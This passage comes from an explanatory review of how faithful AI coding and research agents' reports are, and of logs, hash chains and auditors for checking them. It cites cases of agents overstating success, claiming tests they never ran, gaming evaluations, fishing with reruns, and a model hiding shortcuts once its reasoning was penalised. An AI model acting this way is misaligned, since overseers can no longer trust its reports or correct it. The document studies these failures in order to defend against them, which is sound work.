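A high omission rate is expected when reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session omits at least 93% of the actions (1 − 4/59), even if every claim is true. A useful report doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. The omission rate is also a poor guide to whether the work was sound, since it was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

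An omission misleads when the missing fact would change how a reader understands something in the report. A report that says "I fixed the bug" doesn't mislead by leaving out forty file reads, but one that says "All tests pass" does if it leaves out that the agent ran no tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the claim "All tests pass" in a session whose log showed only file reads and text searches. In another session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check and no push.

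They couldn't establish how common such claims are. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human reader accepted 36%, so they sensibly draw no conclusion from the model's overall count. The model wrongly accepted 37 claims and wrongly rejected seven, a bias in the agent's favor that matters to anyone who plans to have one language model check another's reports.

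Their other main result may matter more for research. In 2,327 sessions, they could compare the agent's stated plan, its log and its report. When an agent followed its plan, the report resembled the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it reduces everything to the order of six types of action, and four claims provide little data. But an agent running an experiment could make the same mistake if it planned five seeds, ran three and reported five.

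### Real work, overstated

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026), also based on SWE-chat, measured how often reports are wrong. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could establish. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those had two or more.

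To see what goes wrong, they separately collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four groups:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the proposed change the user had asked it to update stayed as it was. |
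| Misreported observation | 13% | An agent cut a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". That line shows only that the check ran. |
| Faulty explanation | 12% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence in an app, though no test had isolated that component. |
| Evidence about something else | 8% | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version. |

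(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two groups.)

The shares cover only mistakes that users noticed, so subtle errors are probably underrepresented. Most of these examples involve real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the older server was healthy, so a reviewer who looked only for signs of effort would find plenty. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is an agent reporting a genuine score from an earlier version of the code as the score of the current version.

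In these cases, the error was discovered because a person objected. Resolving it then took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. That's tolerable during a working day, but nobody is there to object during an overnight run.

Software can find some of the unfaithful claims in a report if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report alongside the records of the work that preceded it and looks for the four kinds of problem. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same material, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The instructions given to an automated checker evidently matter a lot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels and the detector may share some errors, so the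 true performance could be lower.

### Research papers that agents wrote

SWE-chat consists of ordinary programming, usually with a developer nearby. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer research projects without supervision. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished ideas for following up their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning. Nine agents attempted all 15. Each of the 135 submissions was supposed to include a paper, the code and the logs. The agents received the rules in advance, including that numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry.

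Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons, which overlap, were:

- The paper and the code didn't match (90 submissions).
- Numbers in the paper contradicted the recorded evidence (85).
- The agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't (68).

A submission failed the check if it failed any single item, so the 114 failures are not a count of fraudulent papers. Only two submissions presented numbers typed into the code as computed results.

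The newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5 submitted 14 papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 submitted five, and GPT-6 Astra submitted none. GPT-6 Astra passed the full integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, but it also judged the whole benchmark, so its lead may partly reflect bias toward its own papers. That bias doesn't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which suggests that simple mismatches between papers and logs are becoming rarer.

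Lee and colleagues then read through the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them they found what they call lenient self-verification, where an agent treats a narrow check as proof of a broader requirement or accepts a result despite evidence against it. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings. The program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. The agent then built a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launcher. The checker computed

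completed runs / scheduled runs = 41/41

when the comparison with the plan would have been

completed runs / planned runs = 41/45

The checker's count was accurate, and the agent relied on it in later reviews, so the four missing experiments were never run. A log of everything that ran wouldn't have exposed the gap either, because it would have no entries for experiments that nobody started. The checker should have taken its list of experiments from a plan saved before the work began.

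Some of the behavior that Lee and colleagues criticize is good record-keeping. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that its method had missed several targets, stopped trying to improve it, and wrote the paper around those results. They count this against the agent because it gave up on the objective, but an honest account of a shortfall is much more useful than a "41/41" to a reader who relies on the paper.

### A misleading account without a false sentence

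In its InnovationEval test, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique and gave each one 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The first two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper.

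The score that matters here is the share of the human technique's gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for its much slower training and removing gains that didn't come from the method. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026). A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) treats Fable 5's result as no improvement.

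The agents' write-ups made their work look better than the transcripts did. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which is much like trying random seeds until one scores well. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for" better saved models. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

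Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". But a reader who knew about the reruns would discount the scores, so leaving out the reruns was misleading in a way that leaving out 40 file reads is not. Checking each sentence against the log might not have caught the agents' omission. The reviewer has to start from the log and ask what the report should have included.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored higher. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it built its technique from a partial copy of SDPO without mentioning this. The evidence includes its search for "SDPO" in the starting code, a minor action that reports normally leave out. It would therefore be a mistake to cut a log down to the actions an agent considers important.

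The InnovationEval results show that a report can give the wrong impression even when a fact-checker can't find a false statement in it. Owen and Bye describe the results as early, and InnovationEval has so far covered one task, so the results don't show how often agents exaggerate in general.

### Is written reasoning better evidence?

The remark about fishing came from Fable 5's own account of what it was doing, not from its write-up. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text can include motives and doubts that the model's report leaves out, and it can help explain actions that the log only lists. Its reliability depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

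Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that this was an accident. A shortcut here means a way of getting a good score without properly doing the task. Google measured three things over the course of training:

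| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

So the model discussed shortcuts much less while apparently taking more of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Roughly, the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would conclude that they had fallen by a tenth, when they had risen by a quarter. Someone who only searched for telltale words would see an even bigger apparent improvement.

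In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a single pair of runs. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Written reasoning is still useful despite this result. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An admission like Fable 5's is strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to invent one. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence, particularly if nobody knows whether any score or penalty in training depended on the model's reasoning. A developer that keeps reasoning as part of the record should therefore record that too.

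Models may also differ in how much they can control what appears in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

In practice, many users also never receive the full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions contained any reasoning, and the median entry was 40 characters long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think these entries are summaries. A team that uses another company's model may have nothing better to store.

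### The sample can't edit the notebook

Recording a result doesn't change a laboratory sample. The A-Lab's powders scattered X-rays the same way whether the software classified them as new or old, so people could re-examine the patterns years later and reach a different conclusion. In Google's training run, however, scoring the model's reasoning changed that reasoning, and nobody can now recover from that run what the model would have written without the penalty.

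A research agent is more like a researcher than a sample, since it does the researcher's job, and people do falsify records, as staff at Able Laboratories did. But a laboratory can keep an analyst away from the audit trail without stopping the analyst from working. This is harder with an agent whose work consists of creating, changing and deleting files, often on the same disk as the scorer and the logs. The agent can also destroy records without intending to deceive anyone, for example by clearing out old files to free space and deleting the only record of the failed runs.

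An agent can also read the record and act on it. This is often useful because the agent can avoid repeating past failures, but it can also spread errors. If an agent writes "data split verified" in its notes, an agent in the next session may assume this is true and never check the data. The notes should include who or what verified the split and a link to the output.

### A log that the agent can't rewrite

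The usual remedy is to have the harness write the log. When the agent requests a command, the harness runs it and records the request, the command that ran, the time, the output, any error code and the fingerprints of files that changed. It sends each entry to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. The log resembles the audit trail that US drug regulators require.

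*Into the Unknown* provides another argument for giving this job to the harness. Its instructions told the agents which files and records to submit, such as a dated plan from before the evaluation and a training log for each seed, but these were inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions. Instructions alone were not enough, at least for the models in that test.

The record should be stored on a separate system that the agent has no permission to access, a precaution that looks more reasonable after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026. An outside reviewer who doesn't want to rely on the word of that system's administrator can use a hash chain to check whether the record has changed.

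A hash is another name for a fingerprint, and a program can compute one for a log entry as easily as for a file. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If *H* is the hash function and *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the contents of three entries, then

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃)

Suppose that an agent runs the same code with three different seeds. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the log might look like this:

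| Entry | Hash of previous entry | Content | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | seed 42, error 0.981 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 3fa9 | seed 137, error 0.974 | c07e |
| 3 | c07e | seed 7, error 0.985 | 81d2 |

On Monday, the harness sends the last hash, 81d2, to a reviewer outside the company. On Friday, the reviewer receives the three entries and recomputes the hashes, starting from the first entry. If the last hash is again 81d2, the entries and their order have not changed since Monday.

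Suppose that by Friday someone has changed the error in entry 1 from 0.981 to 0.991, which would make the second seed look like a bigger improvement. Entry 1's hash is then no longer 3fa9. This changes the input to the second hash, which changes the input to the third, so the reviewer gets a final hash other than 81d2. The reviewer would also notice if someone removed entry 3, because the log would then end in c07e. Real hashes are much longer than four characters. With a common 256-bit hash, a given altered log has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the same final value, which is small enough to ignore.

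Without the copy that the reviewer received on Monday, matching hashes would show only that the entries are consistent with one another, not that they are original. The harness also has to send a new hash often, because the last copy protects only the entries that came before it. At autoresearch's pace, sending a hash every hour would leave up to 12 runs unprotected at a time.

Sometimes a team must delete part of a log, for example because it contains personal data. The team can plan for this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the log entry. If someone later deletes the text, the chain still matches, and a reader can see that something was there.

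### A valid chain with wrong or missing entries

The chain proves that nobody altered the entries after the reviewer received the hash, but not that the entries were true when the harness wrote them. In the case of the linter that changed a learning rate, a harness that logged the agent's intended setting would have put the wrong number into the chain, and the chain would have preserved the error. If an entry contains something the agent wrote, including its reasoning, the log should label it as the agent's statement.

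A true entry can also support a false conclusion. The line about the number of files checked was accurate, and would have been accurate in a hash chain too, but the agent wrongly read it as "All clean".

The chain also does not prove that the log is complete. Git commits form a hash chain because each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the saved files and the previous commit's identifier. When the agent in autoresearch drops a failed experiment from the branch, the remaining commits still form a valid chain, so checking every hash will not reveal that the failures are missing. The chain can reveal a removed entry only if someone outside already holds a hash that covers that entry.

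If the harness numbered the entries and wrote one every minute, even when nothing happened, some gaps would be visible, such as the one left by a recorder that crashed at 2 a.m. This doesn't help with work that the recorder was never set up to observe, like a run that a colleague started by hand from another terminal. To find that, a reviewer needs a second, independent measure of the same activity. Computing bills are a good candidate. If the provider charges for 3,000 GPU-hours and the logged runs add up to 2,600, somebody should find out what used the other 400.

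## Do complete logs help reviewers find flawed research?

Both human and language model reviewers catch many more flaws when they have the logs and code than when they have only the paper. They still miss problems when the evidence is scattered through a long log, and automated reviewers also flag a lot of sound work. Even an accurate log doesn't make up for bad study design.

### Four tests on an invented task

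For *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a research task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning so that no language model could have seen it in training. A model that has memorized the answers to a task can score well without doing sound research. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule accepts rows that meet all of several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red", and rejects the rest. The task is to train a program that predicts whether the rule accepts a given row.

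They gave this task to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper, and tested each for four flaws.

The first was choosing easy benchmarks, the datasets on which a method is tested. The researchers built 20 datasets of varying difficulty, gave them random five-letter names to hide the difficulty, and asked each system to choose four. Next to each name they put a "best previous score", which was higher for the easier datasets. When the scores were shown, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when the researchers left the scores out. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four names on the list, although the order was random every time.

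To test for data leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that applies the hidden rule perfectly will then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score is suspicious. They found no leakage in either system, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in a fourth. The code showed that it got these scores by replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, which its papers didn't always mention. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

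The test for metric misuse used two equally reasonable ways of scoring. One gives extra weight to rows with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ (number of shapes in the row × 1 if correct, 0 if not) / Σ (number of shapes in the row)

The other does the same for colors. The researchers could push one measure below the other by flipping labels only in rows with all four shapes, or all four colors, and then see whether a system reported only the higher one. Neither system favored the higher one. Agent Laboratory followed the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others it chose itself.

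Both systems selected results after seeing the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

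| System and candidate | Chosen with the original test scores | Chosen with the test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

Part of this shift is defensible. A candidate with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score looks broken, so a careful researcher might avoid it too. But such caution can't explain why The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time. Its paper would then present the test score as a fresh measurement, even though that score had helped to choose the experiment, and someone reading only the paper couldn't tell.

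### Spotting the flaws afterwards

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without. When a flaw was too rare, they added it to projects by hand. To add data leakage, for example, they edited the code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match. The reviewer, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered yes or no for each project, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

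Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The F1 score ignores the sound projects that the reviewer correctly passes and concentrates on the flaws:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws caught with logs and code | Sound projects flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
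| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74% | 78.3% | 30% |

Overall F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75. With the paper alone, the reviewer did no better than guessing. A reviewer that called every project flawed would have had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67.

The improvement is large, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Half of the projects in this test were flawed. If only 100 of 1,000 submissions were flawed, the reviewer would, at the overall rates, catch 78 of them and also flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

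The result also has limitations. The researchers describe planting leakage in the code and logs but not in the paper, so the reviewer given only the paper may have had nothing to find. They added the logs and code together, so the logs' contribution can't be separated from the code's. Both the research systems and the reviewer date from 2025.

### Newer agents and reviewers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three newer coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored each manuscript out of 10. Three AI agents then reviewed each paper with read-only access to its code and results, and people checked the papers against the same files.

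| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and results | Papers that didn't match their code or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared once the reviewers could open the files. This is consistent with Codex's tendency to write narrow studies and report them accurately.

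The scores are still a poor way to detect made-up results. Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores fell by almost the same amount, 0.85 and 0.86 points, though Kimi Code's papers failed to match their files more than twice as often. The two kinds of review also used different reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. People found the mismatches by comparing each reported number with the saved results, much as chemists did with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns.

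In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They took 50 claims from a report by their own research system, inflated 25 of them, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. The auditor reached an F1 of 0.965 with the system's structured records and 0.268 with only the report. An inflated number is a simple error that can be checked against the files, so 0.965 probably overstates how well the auditor would do on a subtle flaw in method.

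They also asked eight people to spend up to an hour reviewing a paper with planted errors. Four had the paper and its complete code. The other four also had the records and an AI audit agent they could question. One of the 21 problems the first group reported matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 for the second group. The groups were tiny, and the design doesn't separate the value of the records from the value of the agent. Still, it is sobering that reviewers with the complete code found almost none of the planted errors.

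### Preventing the flaw instead of detecting it

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) began with a pilot in which agents tried to improve published scientific models, using the code and data as originally released. In five of 12 tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation by testing on a favorable part of the data, using test data to choose settings, altering the scoring script, or typing in the final outputs.

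In the main study, the agent that improved the model no longer had access to the test data. It worked in a container with only training data and, where available, validation data. When it had finished, a second agent ran the submitted model on the held-out test set. A third agent read both agents' logs in full, compared suspicious passages with the code, and declared the run clean or compromised. It flagged no runs across 20 benchmarks.

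Clean verdicts could mean that the agents did nothing wrong or that the auditor missed something, so Zhong and colleagues checked the auditor. Models from three companies audited 40 of the runs again, and all 120 verdicts matched. All three models also caught the five known cases from the pilot, and people who checked a sample of 15 clean verdicts agreed with them.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. An auditor that catches five out of five cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 45% (at that rate, it would catch all five about one time in 20). The five cases were also severe. The people who checked the clean verdicts say they inspected the audit reports, which wouldn't include any problem the auditor overlooked.

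Separating the test data is probably the more important safeguard. An agent can't tune its model to data that isn't in its container, even if the auditor is poor. The agent could still describe its method wrongly, but separation prevents several flaws that are hard to find afterwards.

### An accurate log of weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at quality as well as honesty. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with about six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agent's versions as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

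The team also read the raw model calls and all the code, and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. If anything, the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. An auditor looking for misconduct would have been right to pass both projects.

The research itself was flawed in both studies. In the study of how language models take on personas, the agent tested a handful of traits that looked hand-picked. In the study on detecting when data has changed, the agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

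AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, but they listed these objections among dozens of minor complaints, and the agents treated everything on the list as about equally important. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents mostly added caveats and didn't redesign the experiments. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show whether it would recommend accepting a good one.

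The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents do weak research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. The study is still a good reason not to treat a clean audit as a recommendation to publish. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether the experiment could have answered the question.

### Finding the mistake in a long log

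Deciding that a run is flawed is easier than finding where it went wrong. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* notes that automatically identifying the agent and step responsible is still difficult.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin earlier than they had in 37 of those. The two labels are defined somewhat differently, so Claude wasn't necessarily wrong, but in those 37 runs a reviewer would look at a different step depending on which label they followed.

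In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Evidence in a log is not enough if the reader doesn't connect it to the mistake. The researchers left out seven logs longer than 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. A research agent that works for days can easily produce a longer log than that.

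How a log is organized affects whether reviewers find flaws. When Queen and colleagues audited a coding agent that kept its files in one unstructured folder, all three auditors missed that its report had dropped a warning. The agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and the evidence was spread over several experiments. In another system's records, a summary only pointed to a second file that contained the correct figure, and half of the auditors never found it.

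Letting the auditor work through the files in stages also seems to help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 research runs. One judge read the transcript in a single pass and found 63.5% of the failures that the experts found. The other could open files, run code and follow a checklist for each stage of the research, and it found 80.7%. It still missed about a fifth of the failures, and these figures don't count any that the experts missed.

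When a log does let someone find the step where the research went wrong, it can save much of the work. One audit agent in the *DiscoveryAgent* project traced suspiciously convenient predictions to a download of held-out test data and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the download and ran the later rounds again. If they hadn't known the round, they would have had to throw away the whole project or trust all of it.

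### What an auditor shares with the agent

Most of these auditors are language models, often closely related to the agents they audit. *CrossAudit* (2026) cites evidence that language models favor their own writing, partly because they recognize it, and warns that agents with similar training may miss the same problems. It recommends using an auditor from a different company than the agent.

That is sensible, but a second company's model may have learned from much of the same text. Suppose that two auditors each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they have the same blind spots, both will miss the same 20%, and the second auditor adds nothing. We can't tell which case we are in from their agreement alone. The 120 matching verdicts in the study by Zhong and colleagues are what we would expect either from three good auditors checking clean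 runs or from three auditors that all overlook the same flaws. Planted errors are more informative because whoever planted them knows what the auditors should find.

An auditor also reads the agent's notes and may accept a confident explanation of why a shortcut was legitimate. Luo and colleagues point out that people have already hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers, and an agent could do the same in a log. As a precaution, the auditor can examine the code and raw outputs before it sees the agent's account. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar precaution for checking results, in which the agent that reruns the code never sees the reported numbers, so it can't copy them.

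### Which logs should people read?

People can't read everything, and reading only what the auditor flags would never reveal what it misses. They need a random sample of the unflagged runs as well. If a fraction *f* of those runs is flawed, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one flawed run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* = 5%, a reader who samples 20 runs has a 64% chance of finding a flaw, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 runs. These figures assume that the reader recognizes a flaw on seeing it, and the four people who had only the paper and code mostly did not. Reading runs at random is therefore better suited to estimating how often an auditor fails than to catching one rare, serious flaw.

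For that, people should also read the runs behind a paper's main claims, regardless of the auditor's verdict. The X-ray team combined both approaches. Human annotators checked 34 randomly chosen chains of decisions and corrections, plus the chains around two important changes of direction. In the runs that Claude read, errors entered early, so the early planning in a run deserves more attention than a reviewer working backwards from the final score would give it.

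The sample should be drawn after the log is closed, so that neither the agent nor its operator can tidy up the selected runs. It should contain whole runs or decisions, because a few random lines rarely make sense alone. Readers also need practice. Three experts working with Fei and colleagues needed five rounds of labeling to agree well on how to classify the failures.

### Should journals require logs?

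Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. Problems in peer review lead others to similar conclusions. Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that polished writing now takes little effort and is therefore weaker evidence of a careful study. They want reviewers to spend more of their limited time on code and data. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) adds that authors can feature favorable settings in a manuscript and leave out failed experiments.

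The main objection is that reviewers would have to rebuild the software environment, run the code and often debug it, and *Review the Code, Not the Story* acknowledges that many conferences don't have enough people for this. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes that programs first check that the files are complete and consistent, and note whether the history includes any dead ends, since a history without them may have been cleaned up. An agent would then try to reproduce the results. People would review the work last, and the full audit trail would be available to settle disputes.

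On the present evidence, requiring complete logs seems justified for research that agents do largely by themselves. The harness can write the log automatically, so the extra burden on authors is modest, and reviewers without the log are close to guessing about some serious flaws. Journals would need exceptions for personal or confidential data. They should also ask for claim records for the main claims, because many reviewers would struggle to use a huge unstructured folder. When an automated auditor flags a problem, a person should check the specific part of the log it points to. The flag shouldn't be grounds for rejection when false alarms are as common as they were in the 2025 experiment.

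A journal would still see only the projects that someone chose to submit. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Even if every accepted paper came with a complete and honest log, readers would get a misleading idea of how reliable the system is. To correct that, the developer would have to disclose how many projects the system started.

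## What should count as replicating an automated result?

A complete log shows how an agent got a score, but not whether anyone would get that score again. To find out, someone has to repeat the work, and what they learn depends on what they change. A result should therefore count as replicated only with respect to the changes that someone has tried. Four tests are common:

| Test | What changes | What a success rules out | What it leaves open |
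|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Nothing: same code, data, settings and seed | An invented or miscopied score, a missing file, the wrong version of the code | A lucky seed, a bug, leaked test data |
| New-seed rerun | The seed | A score that depended on one lucky start | Bugs and leaks, which affect every seed |
| Rebuild | The code, which someone writes afresh from the description | A gain that came from a bug in the original code or from a step the report left out | A flaw in the described method itself |
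| Transfer test | The data, the model or both | A method that fits only one benchmark or model | Data and models that nobody has tried |

Meiklejohn's song classifier, with its leaky data split, would have passed an identical rerun. It would also have passed a rerun with a new seed, because nearly every random split of the pairs leaks. It might even have passed a rebuild by a new programmer, if the description specified a random split of the pairs.

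The usual terms don't help much because their definitions conflict. Roper and colleagues call a biological finding "reproducible" if a new experiment gives the same result. They note that the US National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting the same answer from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting it from a new study with its own data. Readers told that a result "reproduced" should therefore ask what was different the second time.

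Results from automated systems often have no independent check. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that complete the research loop without a person. Seven only rerun their work mechanically. The eighth system's makers claim a stronger check, without outside confirmation. The ninth had outside validation, but that system predates language model agents.

### Why an identical rerun can differ

An identical rerun on a GPU may give a different score. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total, and on a GPU that order can change between runs. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real GPUs keep more digits, which makes each rounding error smaller, but they do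 so many more additions that the errors can still change the result.

A GPU splits a long sum into parts, works on them at the same time and combines the partial sums. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, names two further sources of variation. Atomic operations let each part add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary. Autotuning lets the software choose between several algorithms, typically by timing them, so the choice can change between runs.

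Changing the hardware makes an exact match less likely. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device will usually produce the same result each time it repeats a matrix multiplication, but different GPU designs aren't guaranteed to use the same routine. Successive generations of NVIDIA chips also round intermediate results differently, in ways the company hasn't officially documented.

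These differences start small, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a model's starting values produced a very different trained model. The two models may still score about equally well.

Researchers can remove much of this variation. PyTorch has deterministic settings, although *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) treats the completeness of their documentation as something to test. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of operations so that different hardware gives the same answer. An exact match is worth requiring when someone suspects tampering, because any difference then needs an explanation. Otherwise, a reviewer can compare the mismatch with the normal spread between runs. If that spread is 0.5 points,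 a rerun that differs by 0.1 is unremarkable, but one that differs by 3 probably used different code or data.

### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes to a model, with one run each, and none of them affects performance. Chance moves each score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The researchers know from many earlier runs that the unchanged model (the baseline) scores 80 on average.

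All 100 changed models also have a true average of 80, but the best of 100 normal draws is typically about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean:

80 + 2.51 × 0.5 ≈ 81.25

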